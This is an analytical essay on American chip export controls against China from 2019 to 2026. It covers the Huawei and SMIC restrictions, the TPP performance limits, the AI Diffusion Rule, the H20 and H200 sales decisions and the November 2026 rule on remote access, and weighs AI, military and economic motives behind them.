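The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Washington accused the company of breaking sanctions on Iran, lying to officials and destroying evidence. It also worried about Huawei's role in building 5G mobile networks. The rules then grew in stages, as CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* explains, because Huawei kept finding other ways to get chips:

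| Date | What Washington restricted | What Huawei could still get |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Goods from the United States | Chips that American firms made abroad, and its own designs made by foreign foundries |
| May 2020 | Foreign production of Huawei's own designs with American technology | Other companies' chips made abroad |
| August 2020 | Any chip made with American technology | Chips that Washington licensed, and its stockpile |

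The second and third steps relied on the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule applied to companies such as TSMC. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, justified the May 2020 change on the grounds that Huawei was undermining the earlier restrictions by developing its own chips.

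Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% in 2021. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year, although part of the drop came from selling its Honor brand. The government justified the rules by citing Huawei's conduct, its networks and its attempts to get round earlier rules. Huawei also designed AI chips, however, so an official worried about Chinese AI would have had reason to welcome the rules.

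The Trump administration also targeted chip factories. In early 2020 it reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government to keep EUV lithography machines out of China, as ASML was preparing to ship some. The Dutch defence ministry strongly supported such limits. In December 2020 the United States added SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, to its Entity List, citing the company's links to the Chinese military. Officials would by default deny export licences for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and judge other applications case by case.

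That wording left a large loophole, because nearly all the machines used to make advanced chips can also make older ones. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Washington approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. If officials were already trying to keep China from building advanced AI, the rule and the licences were poorly suited to that aim.

### AI enters the record

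Beijing made AI a national priority before Washington began these restrictions. The State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016) counted a vast range of new technologies as strategic. In July 2017 the State Council issued a separate plan for AI. Under it, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The plan covered uses from factories and hospitals to defence and called for new AI chips. From then on AI was one of China's reasons for wanting better chips, but Beijing had set up its chip fund three years earlier.

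In the United States, the defence authorisation act of August 2018 included a new export control law, barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired. In March 2021 the commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and work with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict lithography machines. These recommendations were not policy, but they gave officials a detailed case for restricting chips because of AI well before the export controls of October 2022. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against an AI motive for China's 2014 chip fund than against one for US actions after 2018.

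### What changed in 2022

The early start shows that the United States and China would have had a serious dispute over chips even without AI, but not that it would have become so severe. The American dispute with Japan faded after a few years. American companies did well in microprocessors, foreign companies reached 20.2% of the Japanese market at the end of 1992, and the American and Japanese governments dropped most of their 1986 agreement. AI may explain why the dispute with China did not fade in the same way, but so may military hostility, since Japan was an ally.

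The October 2022 controls covered all of China, unlike the earlier lists of named organisations, and focused on AI chips and the means of making them. CSIS adds that the new controls were meant to push China's best chipmakers backwards, whereas earlier ones had let China keep advancing, but more slowly.

Washington could have extended its chip controls to all of China without considering AI, because narrower rules had failed, as Allen argued. Huawei had worked around two sets of rules, and SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest, despite its listing. That failure is a much weaker explanation for the focus on AI chips. The Huawei rules had done the most damage to the company's phone business, and a government that only wanted to extend those rules would have had little reason to single out the processors that train AI models.

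Some of the restrictions and subsidies that grew after 2022 had already been growing. People in the industry told CSIS that Washington was refusing nearly all licences for SMIC's most advanced factories after August 2021, more than a year before the new controls and the release of ChatGPT. China's national chip fund had also grown between its first and second rounds, so the larger third round continued an existing trend. AI therefore seems to explain which chips Washington singled out in 2022 better than it explains the general growth of restrictions and subsidies.

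## What the American chip rules of 2022 to 2025 restrict, and the reasons they give

Officials who write export controls have to set exact numerical limits, and American officials also publish their reasons. In October 2022, the limits on chips focused more on AI than the published reasons did, which were mostly about weapons and surveillance. By January 2025, the published reasons were mainly about AI. The limits on chip factories covered much more than AI from the start.

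### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls, issued the October 2022 controls as a single rule with two halves, one of which covers AI chips and supercomputers. An exporter needs a licence to send China a chip above certain speed limits, or a computer containing one, and the bureau set a presumption of denial for most applications. The limits also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

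A separate clause covers many weaker chips if the exporter knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a machine that can do at least 100 million billion calculations a second with 64-bit numbers, or twice as many with 32-bit numbers. It must also fit within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 metres long, 12 wide and 5 high.

The other half covers chipmaking. Exporters need a licence to send any American item, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory that they know makes chips past one of these limits:

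| Type of chip | Limit | Common uses |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or transistors built up from the surface instead of flat | Processors for phones, computers and AI |
| NAND flash memory | 128 layers or more | Storage in phones, laptops and data centres |
| DRAM | 18 nanometres or below | Working memory in almost every computer |

Americans need a licence to help such a factory, even if the goods involved are not American. The bureau also restricted supplies to Chinese companies that build their own chipmaking equipment.

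Officials gave three main reasons for the limits on chips and supercomputers. They wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to watch its own citizens with AI tools. The bureau noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said it wanted to limit China's development of AI for harmful uses. But it treated AI mainly as a means to better weapons and closer surveillance, and did not mention systems that might outperform people at most work.

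In its background explanation of the chipmaking half of the October 2022 rule, the bureau wrote about simulating missiles and nuclear explosions, and cited an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It did not mention AI there. The published reasons alone suggest that the rule was a military measure in which AI was one concern among several.

The bureau also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that Washington had listed between 2015 and 2021. Seven are supercomputing centres and four are universities. Six are companies such as SenseTime and Megvii that sell face recognition and similar software, and most of the others design chips or build computers. The internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which were developing large language models at the time, are not among the 28, but the country-wide limits, the new part of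 the rule, apply to them.

### Total processing performance

The bureau needed a number that would separate chips it wanted to stop from the billions of ordinary ones. The name it now uses is total processing performance (TPP), which it defined in 2023 to tidy up an almost identical calculation from 2022:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the length, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

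Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when officials drafted the rule, can do 156 trillion of these combined steps a second with 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. The score is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip works twice as fast but the bit length is half as large. The bureau set the limit at 4,800, just below the A100's score. The newer H200 scores about 15,800.

The A100 is close to the limit, which suggests that officials started from a well-known AI chip and set the limit to match. But the limit also catches chips that weapons designers would want. AMD's MI250X, which powers the American research supercomputer Frontier, scores about 6,100 by the company's published figures, whether it works with the 16-bit numbers that AI developers prefer or the 64-bit numbers that simulations need. TPP alone can't show which of these uses worried officials more.

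### Nvidia's way round the limit

In 2022 the limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. This singled out chips built to work in large groups. When thousands of chips train a model together, they have to share their results constantly, and a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. A gaming card like Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4,800, but its connections are too slow, so it did not need a licence under this part of the 2022 rule.

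The A100 could exchange exactly 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, which computed just as fast but could exchange only 400.

This change did little to hold back Chinese developers, as a rough example shows. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each chip must send a two-byte adjustment for every parameter after each training step, or 140 gigabytes in total. The A100 would take about 0.47 seconds to send this data, and the A800 about 0.70. If the calculations in each step take ten seconds, the A800's slower connections make training only about 2% slower. Developers can reduce that difference by sending data while the chips are still calculating.

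In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test because it had concluded that chips outside its limits could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test, according to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If officials had cared only about the fastest supercomputers, they could have relied on the separate supercomputer clause instead of changing the chip limits.

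### The October 2023 rule

Once the bureau dropped the connection test, Chinese buyers could get round a limit on each chip by buying several weaker ones, but a much lower limit would have caught gaming cards and old data-centre chips that officials were happy to let China buy. So the bureau added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6. Chips with a high density are usually newer and use less electricity for the same work, so running many of them together costs less.

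Officials also asked whether a company had designed or marketed a chip for data centres. For chips that met this description, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set these limits on sales to China:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
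| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | To notify officials, who have 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | To notify officials, who have 25 days to object |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres needed only the notification, and only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 fell into this group. The bureau asked the public how it could exempt more chips that raised no concerns about "training large-scale AI systems". This strongly suggests that officials wanted the rule to stop such training and interfere with as little else as possible. The bureau had also told a company that it never meant the 2022 limits to cover telecoms equipment, although some routers and switches might exceed them.

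The reasons changed as well. In 2022 officials listed AI as one use of advanced computing. In 2023 they described large general-purpose AI models, especially "frontier" models, as a danger that the chips would make possible. They said such models could help China design weapons, plan operations, guide hypersonic missiles and carry out cyberattacks. The bureau called these concerns "paramount" in its decision to issue the rule. Officials still justified the limits by what AI could do for China's armed forces, but they now mainly wanted to prevent the training of AI models.

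The bureau also tried to stop Chinese companies from training models abroad. It extended the chip limits to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, though it expected to approve most sales to local buyers except in countries under American arms embargoes. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary now needed a licence for the chips almost anywhere. CSET quotes the bureau's explanation that Chinese companies might otherwise set up servers in other countries and continue to train their AI models. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a foreign cloud provider, and the bureau only asked for advice on what to do about that.

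Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under both of the new lower limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. The chip also has a lot of fast memory, which neither measure counts, so it runs finished models better than its TPP suggests. The omission of memory shows that in 2023 officials were thinking mostly about training.

### Memory and factory tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes this memory as critical to training and running AI at scale. AI chips use nearly all HBM, so this restriction targets AI about as narrowly as any in the rules. It hindered Chinese companies that design their own AI chips, because they need HBM even if they can get the processors made.

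The October 2022 rule's limits on ordinary memory are less directly tied to AI. The AI reason for restricting DRAM is indirect: HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, so a factory that masters DRAM can try to make HBM. A similar argument applies to logic chips. The same machines can produce AI chips and phone processors, so officials could not stop a factory from making AI chips without also stopping it from making phone processors.

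The limit on NAND flash is much harder to explain this way. Flash stores files when the power is off, and AI chips don't contain it. AI data centres use flash drives, but nearly every phone and laptop uses flash too. The bureau justified the limit by citing the military and intelligence uses of advanced memory, which include storing more data. China's Yangtze Memory was becoming a serious competitor to Samsung and Micron in flash at the time, so the limit also served an economic purpose, whether or not officials intended it to. Allen argues that the United States restricted chips and the means of making them together to keep China from replacing what it could no longer buy. That explains the limits on logic chips well, but it does little to explain the limit on flash.

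The bureau also treated factories in China differently depending on who owned them. It set a presumption of denial for advanced factories owned by Chinese companies, but would judge applications case by case if the owner was based in the United States or one of a group of friendly countries. Samsung and SK Hynix, which have large memory factories in China, could therefore hope to keep them supplied. Officials seem to have worried less about factories in China making advanced memory than about Chinese companies learning to make it. That is consistent with wanting to limit China's industrial independence, a goal that could serve military, economic or AI aims.

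The limits on chipmaking are relevant to AI, but officials would have had military reasons for most of them even without it. They resemble the restrictions that the United States placed on SMIC in 2020. A limit counts as driven by AI if it would not make sense without AI. The limits on AI chips and high-bandwidth memory meet that test, and the limit on flash memory does not. The limits on logic-chip factories could have come from either AI or military concerns.

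### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Earlier rules kept chips from China and other countries that the US government distrusted, but this one required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country, with exceptions.

Companies based in 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they promised not to pass them on. The strict limits on China and other countries under American arms embargoes did not change. Buyers everywhere else, including India, Poland and Switzerland, faced quotas. The White House said that small orders, up to about 1,700 advanced chips, would not need a licence, and that a country could otherwise buy the equivalent of about 50,000.

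The Bureau of Industry and Security measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), so a country could buy more chips if they were weaker. Each country outside the partner and embargoed groups had 790 million TPP to use by the end of 2027, enough for 50,000 H200s. The bureau applied a presumption of denial to certain very large orders of the kind needed to train advanced models. A company that wanted more chips could apply for approved status by agreeing to strict security measures, and the chips it then bought would not count against the country's quota, according to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

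The quotas are strong evidence of an AI motive because they would have done little to stop other uses of the chips. A country could have bought more chips within its quota than there are processors in El Capitan, the American supercomputer for nuclear weapons work. The bureau said that its earlier rules dealt with the danger of sending even small numbers of chips to military and intelligence services in hostile countries, while the new limits dealt with groups of chips large enough to train the most advanced AI models.

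The rule was also the first in this series to restrict AI models themselves. A model's weights are the parameters adjusted during training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and the bureau warned that a thief could send them anywhere in the world instantly. The bureau therefore required a licence to export the weights of certain very large models.

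The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. Running at 40% of their top speed with 16-bit numbers, 50,000 H200s would reach it in about two months. A country could therefore have trained a model of that size within its quota, but officials expected the leading models to be much larger by 2027. The officials wanted these countries to be able to build any model "short of the frontier".

The limits on weights had large exceptions. They did not apply to published weights, or to the unpublished weights of models weaker than the best published ones, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Companies from America and its partner countries could send weights to most of the world without a licence if they met the security conditions. Foreign customers could also keep using American models over the internet. But the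 bureau warned cloud providers that they might be aiding an illegal export of weights if they helped a company from outside the partner countries train a model above the threshold.

Officials now gave reasons specific to advanced AI. They worried that models might help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and cited dangers from non-state groups as well as states. They also wanted time to understand each new generation of models and develop safeguards before the most powerful ones spread. Neither commercial interests nor concern about China's armed forces would alone have given them much reason to delay AI in Switzerland. But the bureau also said that American security required the United States to keep its technological lead in the AI industry, which is consistent with economic aims too.

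The Diffusion Rule is therefore the clearest case of AI driving policy, but also the least secure, because the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. It shows what one group of officials believed at the end of their time in office. Those officials had written nothing like it in October 2022, when the contest over chips was already severe.

### Why officials write about weapons

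The main law behind these rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives officials with commercial aims a reason to cite security instead, so the published reasons are a biased record of what officials wanted.

The limits on what Americans may do in Chinese chip factories show the law's influence most clearly. When the bureau wrote the 2022 rule, it could restrict what individual Americans did abroad only if the activity was connected to a short list of dangers, which included nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence but not AI. The bureau therefore said that helping an advanced chip factory could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. When a company questioned this, the bureau conceded that the work might sometimes have nothing to do with such weapons, but said there was a significant possibility that it did.

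A commenter also objected to the bureau's military argument, saying that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips. The bureau accepted that some might, but answered that China needed advanced chips for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design other weapons. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain why officials needed to stop China from buying far more AI chips than weapons designers need.

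The bureau told critics who accused it of protectionism that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures", which it would have said whether or not it was true. Under the 2018 law, keeping America's lead in technology is part of national security, so officials could pursue an economic aim without calling it one. In the same replies, they said that the best policy would restrict China's access to key technologies and promote American and allied leadership.

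The published reasons may therefore understate both economic aims and concern about AI. In 2022 an official who feared that China would build the most capable AI had to explain why that would threaten national security. Rules justified by the threat of nuclear weapons and missiles were easier to defend in court and to explain to allies. So the shift in stated reasons from weapons in 2022 to AI models in 2023 and 2025 does not prove that officials changed their minds. ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar by then, and they may have felt able to say more.

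Washington's low spending on enforcement is some evidence that Congress, which sets the budget, did not see chips as decisive, but it is weaker evidence about the officials who wrote the rules. According to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all American exports with civilian and military uses. Smugglers had arranged single deals worth more than half that budget.

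### Did the rules come from AI safety researchers?

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, an article in The Cairo Review that criticizes the controls, traces them largely to two ideas. One is "compute governance", which holds that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. Chips suit this because they are physical objects that officials can count and few companies can make the best ones. The other is the idea of chokepoints, which had become popular in Washington for reasons well beyond AI.

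On this account, researchers worried about the misuse of AI developed the first idea. The essay cites a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. In 2021 and 2022 the focus shifted from misuse by anyone to China. CSET, with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, promoted using chokepoints to slow China's AI. Several former CSET staff then went to work in the White House and the Commerce Department, where they shaped the controls and influenced Sullivan.

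If this is right, it strongly supports the AI explanation, because it would mean that people who wanted to control advanced AI designed the rules and that the military reasons came second. The essay also calls the military reasons misguided, since the companies building China's best models are civilian and have few or no links to its armed forces. Washington answered that China's policy of military-civil fusion made the distinction between civilian and military companies unreliable.

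The bureau itself describes how it wrote the rules quite differently. For the 2022 rule, it cited earlier cases against Chinese supercomputing centres and said it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry. It later worked closely with one of these committees on the formula for TPP. In 2023 it described the 2022 controls as consistent with the policy Sullivan had announced. For the Diffusion Rule, it consulted the Defense, Energy and State departments, the intelligence agencies and technical experts. The bureau doesn't mention compute governance or CSET in any of these statements.

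That omission is weak evidence against the essay's claim, because agencies rarely credit think tanks or former employers in a legal text. The statements do cast some doubt on another of the essay's complaints, that nobody tried to bring in people who understood the industry. But the bureau was in a hurry in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers, and companies later complained that it had not consulted them properly.

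The content of the rules is a better test of the claim, which fits some rules much better than others. The Diffusion Rule follows the logic of compute governance almost step by step. Officials explained how training works, noted that the best models need ever larger groups of chips, and concluded that limits on those chips could control where such models appear. They also worried that people outside governments would misuse AI, as the researchers had before the focus shifted to China. The chip limits of 2023 follow much of the same logic.

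The chipmaking half of the 2022 rule fits the chokepoint idea better. The bureau said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed but could not make. Before the shift that the essay dates to 2021 and 2022, the United States had already used this approach against Huawei and SMIC, and had worked to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. People interested in compute governance may have helped extend these existing methods to AI chips and to the whole of China.

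## What Washington chose in 2025 and 2026 when its aims conflicted

President Trump took office in January 2025 wanting export sales, a trade deal with China and good terms with the chip industry, and the chip rules he inherited hindered all three. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that those rules are about advanced AI and "not primarily about semiconductors themselves". If so, Washington would have protected its lead in compute even when that meant giving up exports or a trade deal. A government that mainly wanted wealth would have sold chips wherever the sales did not help a future competitor. One that mainly feared China's armed forces would have refused Chinese buyers but cared little what countries such as Switzerland bought. One that wanted leverage would have kept China buying its chips and traded away controls for concessions.

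The administration's decisions went back and forth:

| Date | What Washington did | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume for a share of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter |
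| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Opened case-by-case review of H200 sales to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to AI chips | Tighter |

### Dropping the Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its worldwide quotas on AI chips "necessary to protect U.S. national security". Four months later, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. The chip industry and American allies had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of later events. Officials promised a replacement without settling its contents. They did not formally repeal most of the rule, including its limits on exporting model weights, until November 2026, so for 18 months companies could not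 be sure which parts still applied.

The economic and military accounts both explain this easily, since neither gave much reason to impose the quotas. The AI account explains it poorly, because the Diffusion Rule was the measure most motivated by fear of advanced AI.

After dropping the quotas, Washington took a year and a half to restrict Chinese companies' rental of American chips in South-East Asia, including in countries the quotas would have covered. Officials could have cared about the AI lead and still thought quotas were a clumsy way to protect it, since they kept the strict limits on sales to China. But in that case one would expect them to have replaced the quotas sooner.

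### Banning the H20 and selling it again

By the spring of 2025, Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to get round the 2023 limits. The order was worth over $16 billion, according to *The H20 Problem*, in which the think tank IFP argued for stopping the sale. Together those chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 3.1 billion, nearly four times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a country like India buy by the end of 2027.

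TPP also understates what the H20 can do. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each word of an answer, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as the H200, but its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second against the H200's 4,800. If a model fills 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read it 57 times a second and the H200 69 times, so a single user would get words from the H20 nearly as fast as from the H200.

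In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. IFP had recommended imposing such a requirement by letter, which lets officials stop a particular product without rewriting the published limits. The requirement fits the view that the pursuit of advanced AI drives the competition, because the H20's main attraction was how well it ran trained AI models.

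The restriction lasted about three months. In July, after Jensen Huang lobbied against it, the administration said it would allow the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

Washington's 15% share of the $16 billion order would have been $2.4 billion. That is a lot for an export licence, but the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it probably did not reverse the ban for the money. The payment is still hard to reconcile with the view that the ban was about security, because a chip is just as useful to a Chinese AI laboratory or the Chinese army after Nvidia has paid Washington a share of the price. The 2018 export control law also forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence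 application, presumably to keep payment from influencing officials' decisions.

A more natural reading is that officials thought the H20 posed a modest danger and was useful in negotiations. That would fit both the leverage account and Lutnick's hope of making Chinese developers dependent on American technology. It is hard to say how far they would have gone, because Beijing soon discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

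### Suspending the rule on affiliates

The Entity List names individual companies, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. To stop this, BIS published a rule on 30 September 2025 that automatically extended the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Their stakes counted together, so 30% held by one listed company and 20% by another would be enough. The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple car chips, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the list.

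BIS suspended the restrictions six weeks later. Under its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the suspension lasts a year from 10 November 2025, after which the restrictions return automatically. BIS estimated that the suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that it followed trade talks between the United States and China.

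When the one-year suspension ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the restrictions again, until 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. China had set its own suspension of rare-earth controls to end on the same date. On 9 November, China also extended its suspension of an export ban on 16 American organisations by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes that decision to an agreement in the latest round of trade talks, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the American extension as part of the same truce.

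The matching dates leave little doubt that Washington was exchanging the affiliates rule for Chinese restraint. This is good evidence that export controls had become a bargaining tool, a description BIS had long avoided. It is weaker evidence of how much Washington prioritised AI, because every buyer in China, whether or not a listed company owned it, already needed a licence for advanced AI chips. Suspending the rule mostly made it easier for subsidiaries to buy less restricted goods, such as ordinary chips and factory parts. A government that put AI first could have made this trade without giving up much of what it cared about.

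### Opening the door to the H200

The H200 was a much bigger concession. Its TPP of about 15,832 is more than three times the limit of 4,800 above which BIS had refused nearly all sales to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it there if the government received 25%. The rule that followed in January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that meet these conditions:

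| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Processing | TPP below 21,000 |
| Memory | Total bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau of no more than 50% of that product's shipments to customers in the United States |
| American supply | No delay to American orders, and no diversion of foundry capacity from chips for American users that are as advanced or better |
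| Buyer | No prohibited military use, and checks on who uses the chips remotely |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory confirms each shipment's performance |

BIS seems to have chosen the technical limits to fit existing products, much as it had set the 2022 limit just below Nvidia's A100. It named AMD's MI325X as another chip that would qualify. AMD lists that chip at a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, just inside both limits. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both. The memory limit closes the gap that had allowed the H20, which suggests that officials were now thinking about running models as well as training them.

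The volume cap is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship 500,000 to China. Those chips would have about two and a half times the processing performance of the whole H20 order. Feith, who wants tighter controls, cites estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. A B300 does a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so 500,000 H200s would add more computing capacity than the estimates give for Huawei's whole output that year.

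IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales at the full cap would raise China's total processing power to more than three and a half times its projected level for 2026. 280,000 H200s would be enough for DeepSeek to match Colossus 2, one of the largest American AI data centres, as it stood in March 2026. Actual sales could be lower than the cap, because they depend on how many licences Washington grants and how many chips Beijing lets its companies buy.

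BIS said the rule was necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but did not explain how selling better chips to the main competitor would do that. The rule's conditions suggest that the U.S. would keep its lead because American companies would get the newest chips and have all their orders filled, while China bought older chips in smaller numbers. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a willingness to trade strict exclusion for managed access. People could support this if they believed a large lead was enough, but not if they wanted the largest possible lead, as Jake Sullivan did in 2022.

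The rule also counts against the military account. In January 2026 Washington resumed separating China's civilian buyers from its military ones, a distinction it had abandoned in 2022, and asked sellers to certify that no prohibited military user was involved. IAPS thinks such promises can't be checked well enough, and expects the sales to help military AI. Chinese companies had not become more independent of the state, so officials must have decided either that the danger was smaller than their predecessors believed or that the deal was worth the risk.

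Some of the detailed terms make sense mainly as a way to collect money. The easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States, though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Routing them through America allows the laboratory tests and lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips arrive. BIS would still refuse by default to license the same chips for a Chinese company's data centres abroad. A model trained in Malaysia is no less capable than one trained in Shanghai, so concern about Chinese AI doesn't explain the stricter treatment of overseas data centres, though fear of smuggling might.

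### Restricting chip rentals

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an AI chip could usually rent one. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert. The customer receives only the results of a calculation, and the chip stays where it is. This left a large gap in Washington's efforts to limit where Chinese companies train AI models.

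BIS released a rule to narrow it in mid-November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Converted into H200s, that is:

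12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre could therefore serve such customers with at most 757 H200s without crossing the threshold. This is far too few to train a leading model. According to CSIS, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors. If these were A100s, their combined TPP was about 125 million, or ten times the threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, 757 H200s would take more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule's limits on model weights began.

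They could still run a large service. A trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, fits on eight H200s, so 758 could hold 94 copies. But the rule seems harsher on training than on serving users, because BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, meaning ones that share work and data as a single system. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with one another, so a Chinese company could apparently run them on a few hundred chips in each of many separate data centres. Splitting up the chips to get round the limit is much less useful for training, where they have to communicate.

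The rule also exempts recommendation systems, the software that picks videos for social media users and products for shoppers (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These systems are AI, run on the same chips, and earn Chinese internet companies a lot of money. Officials who wanted to damage those companies' business would have had no reason to exempt these systems. The exemption suggests that officials were worried about general AI models, although it could also have resulted from lobbying by cloud companies that serve Chinese customers.

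Other parts of the rule look more commercial. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, which gives these companies an advantage over local competitors.

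### Who wrote the rule, and when

The Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, as BIS (2026) announced. This is very unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Lutnick, had defended selling chips to China.

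Treasury and Commerce had just quarrelled in public over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that Trump said he understood both sides. By Trump's account, Lutnick may have put the trade truce ahead of enforcing the chip controls.

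So the November rule may show that different officials now ran chip policy, not that the government had changed its mind about AI. It may also show that the administration was in political trouble. The Democrats had won control of Congress on 3 November, and Morrison Foerster notes that people expected them to scrutinize the chip controls. The House had already passed a bill to restrict remote access. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

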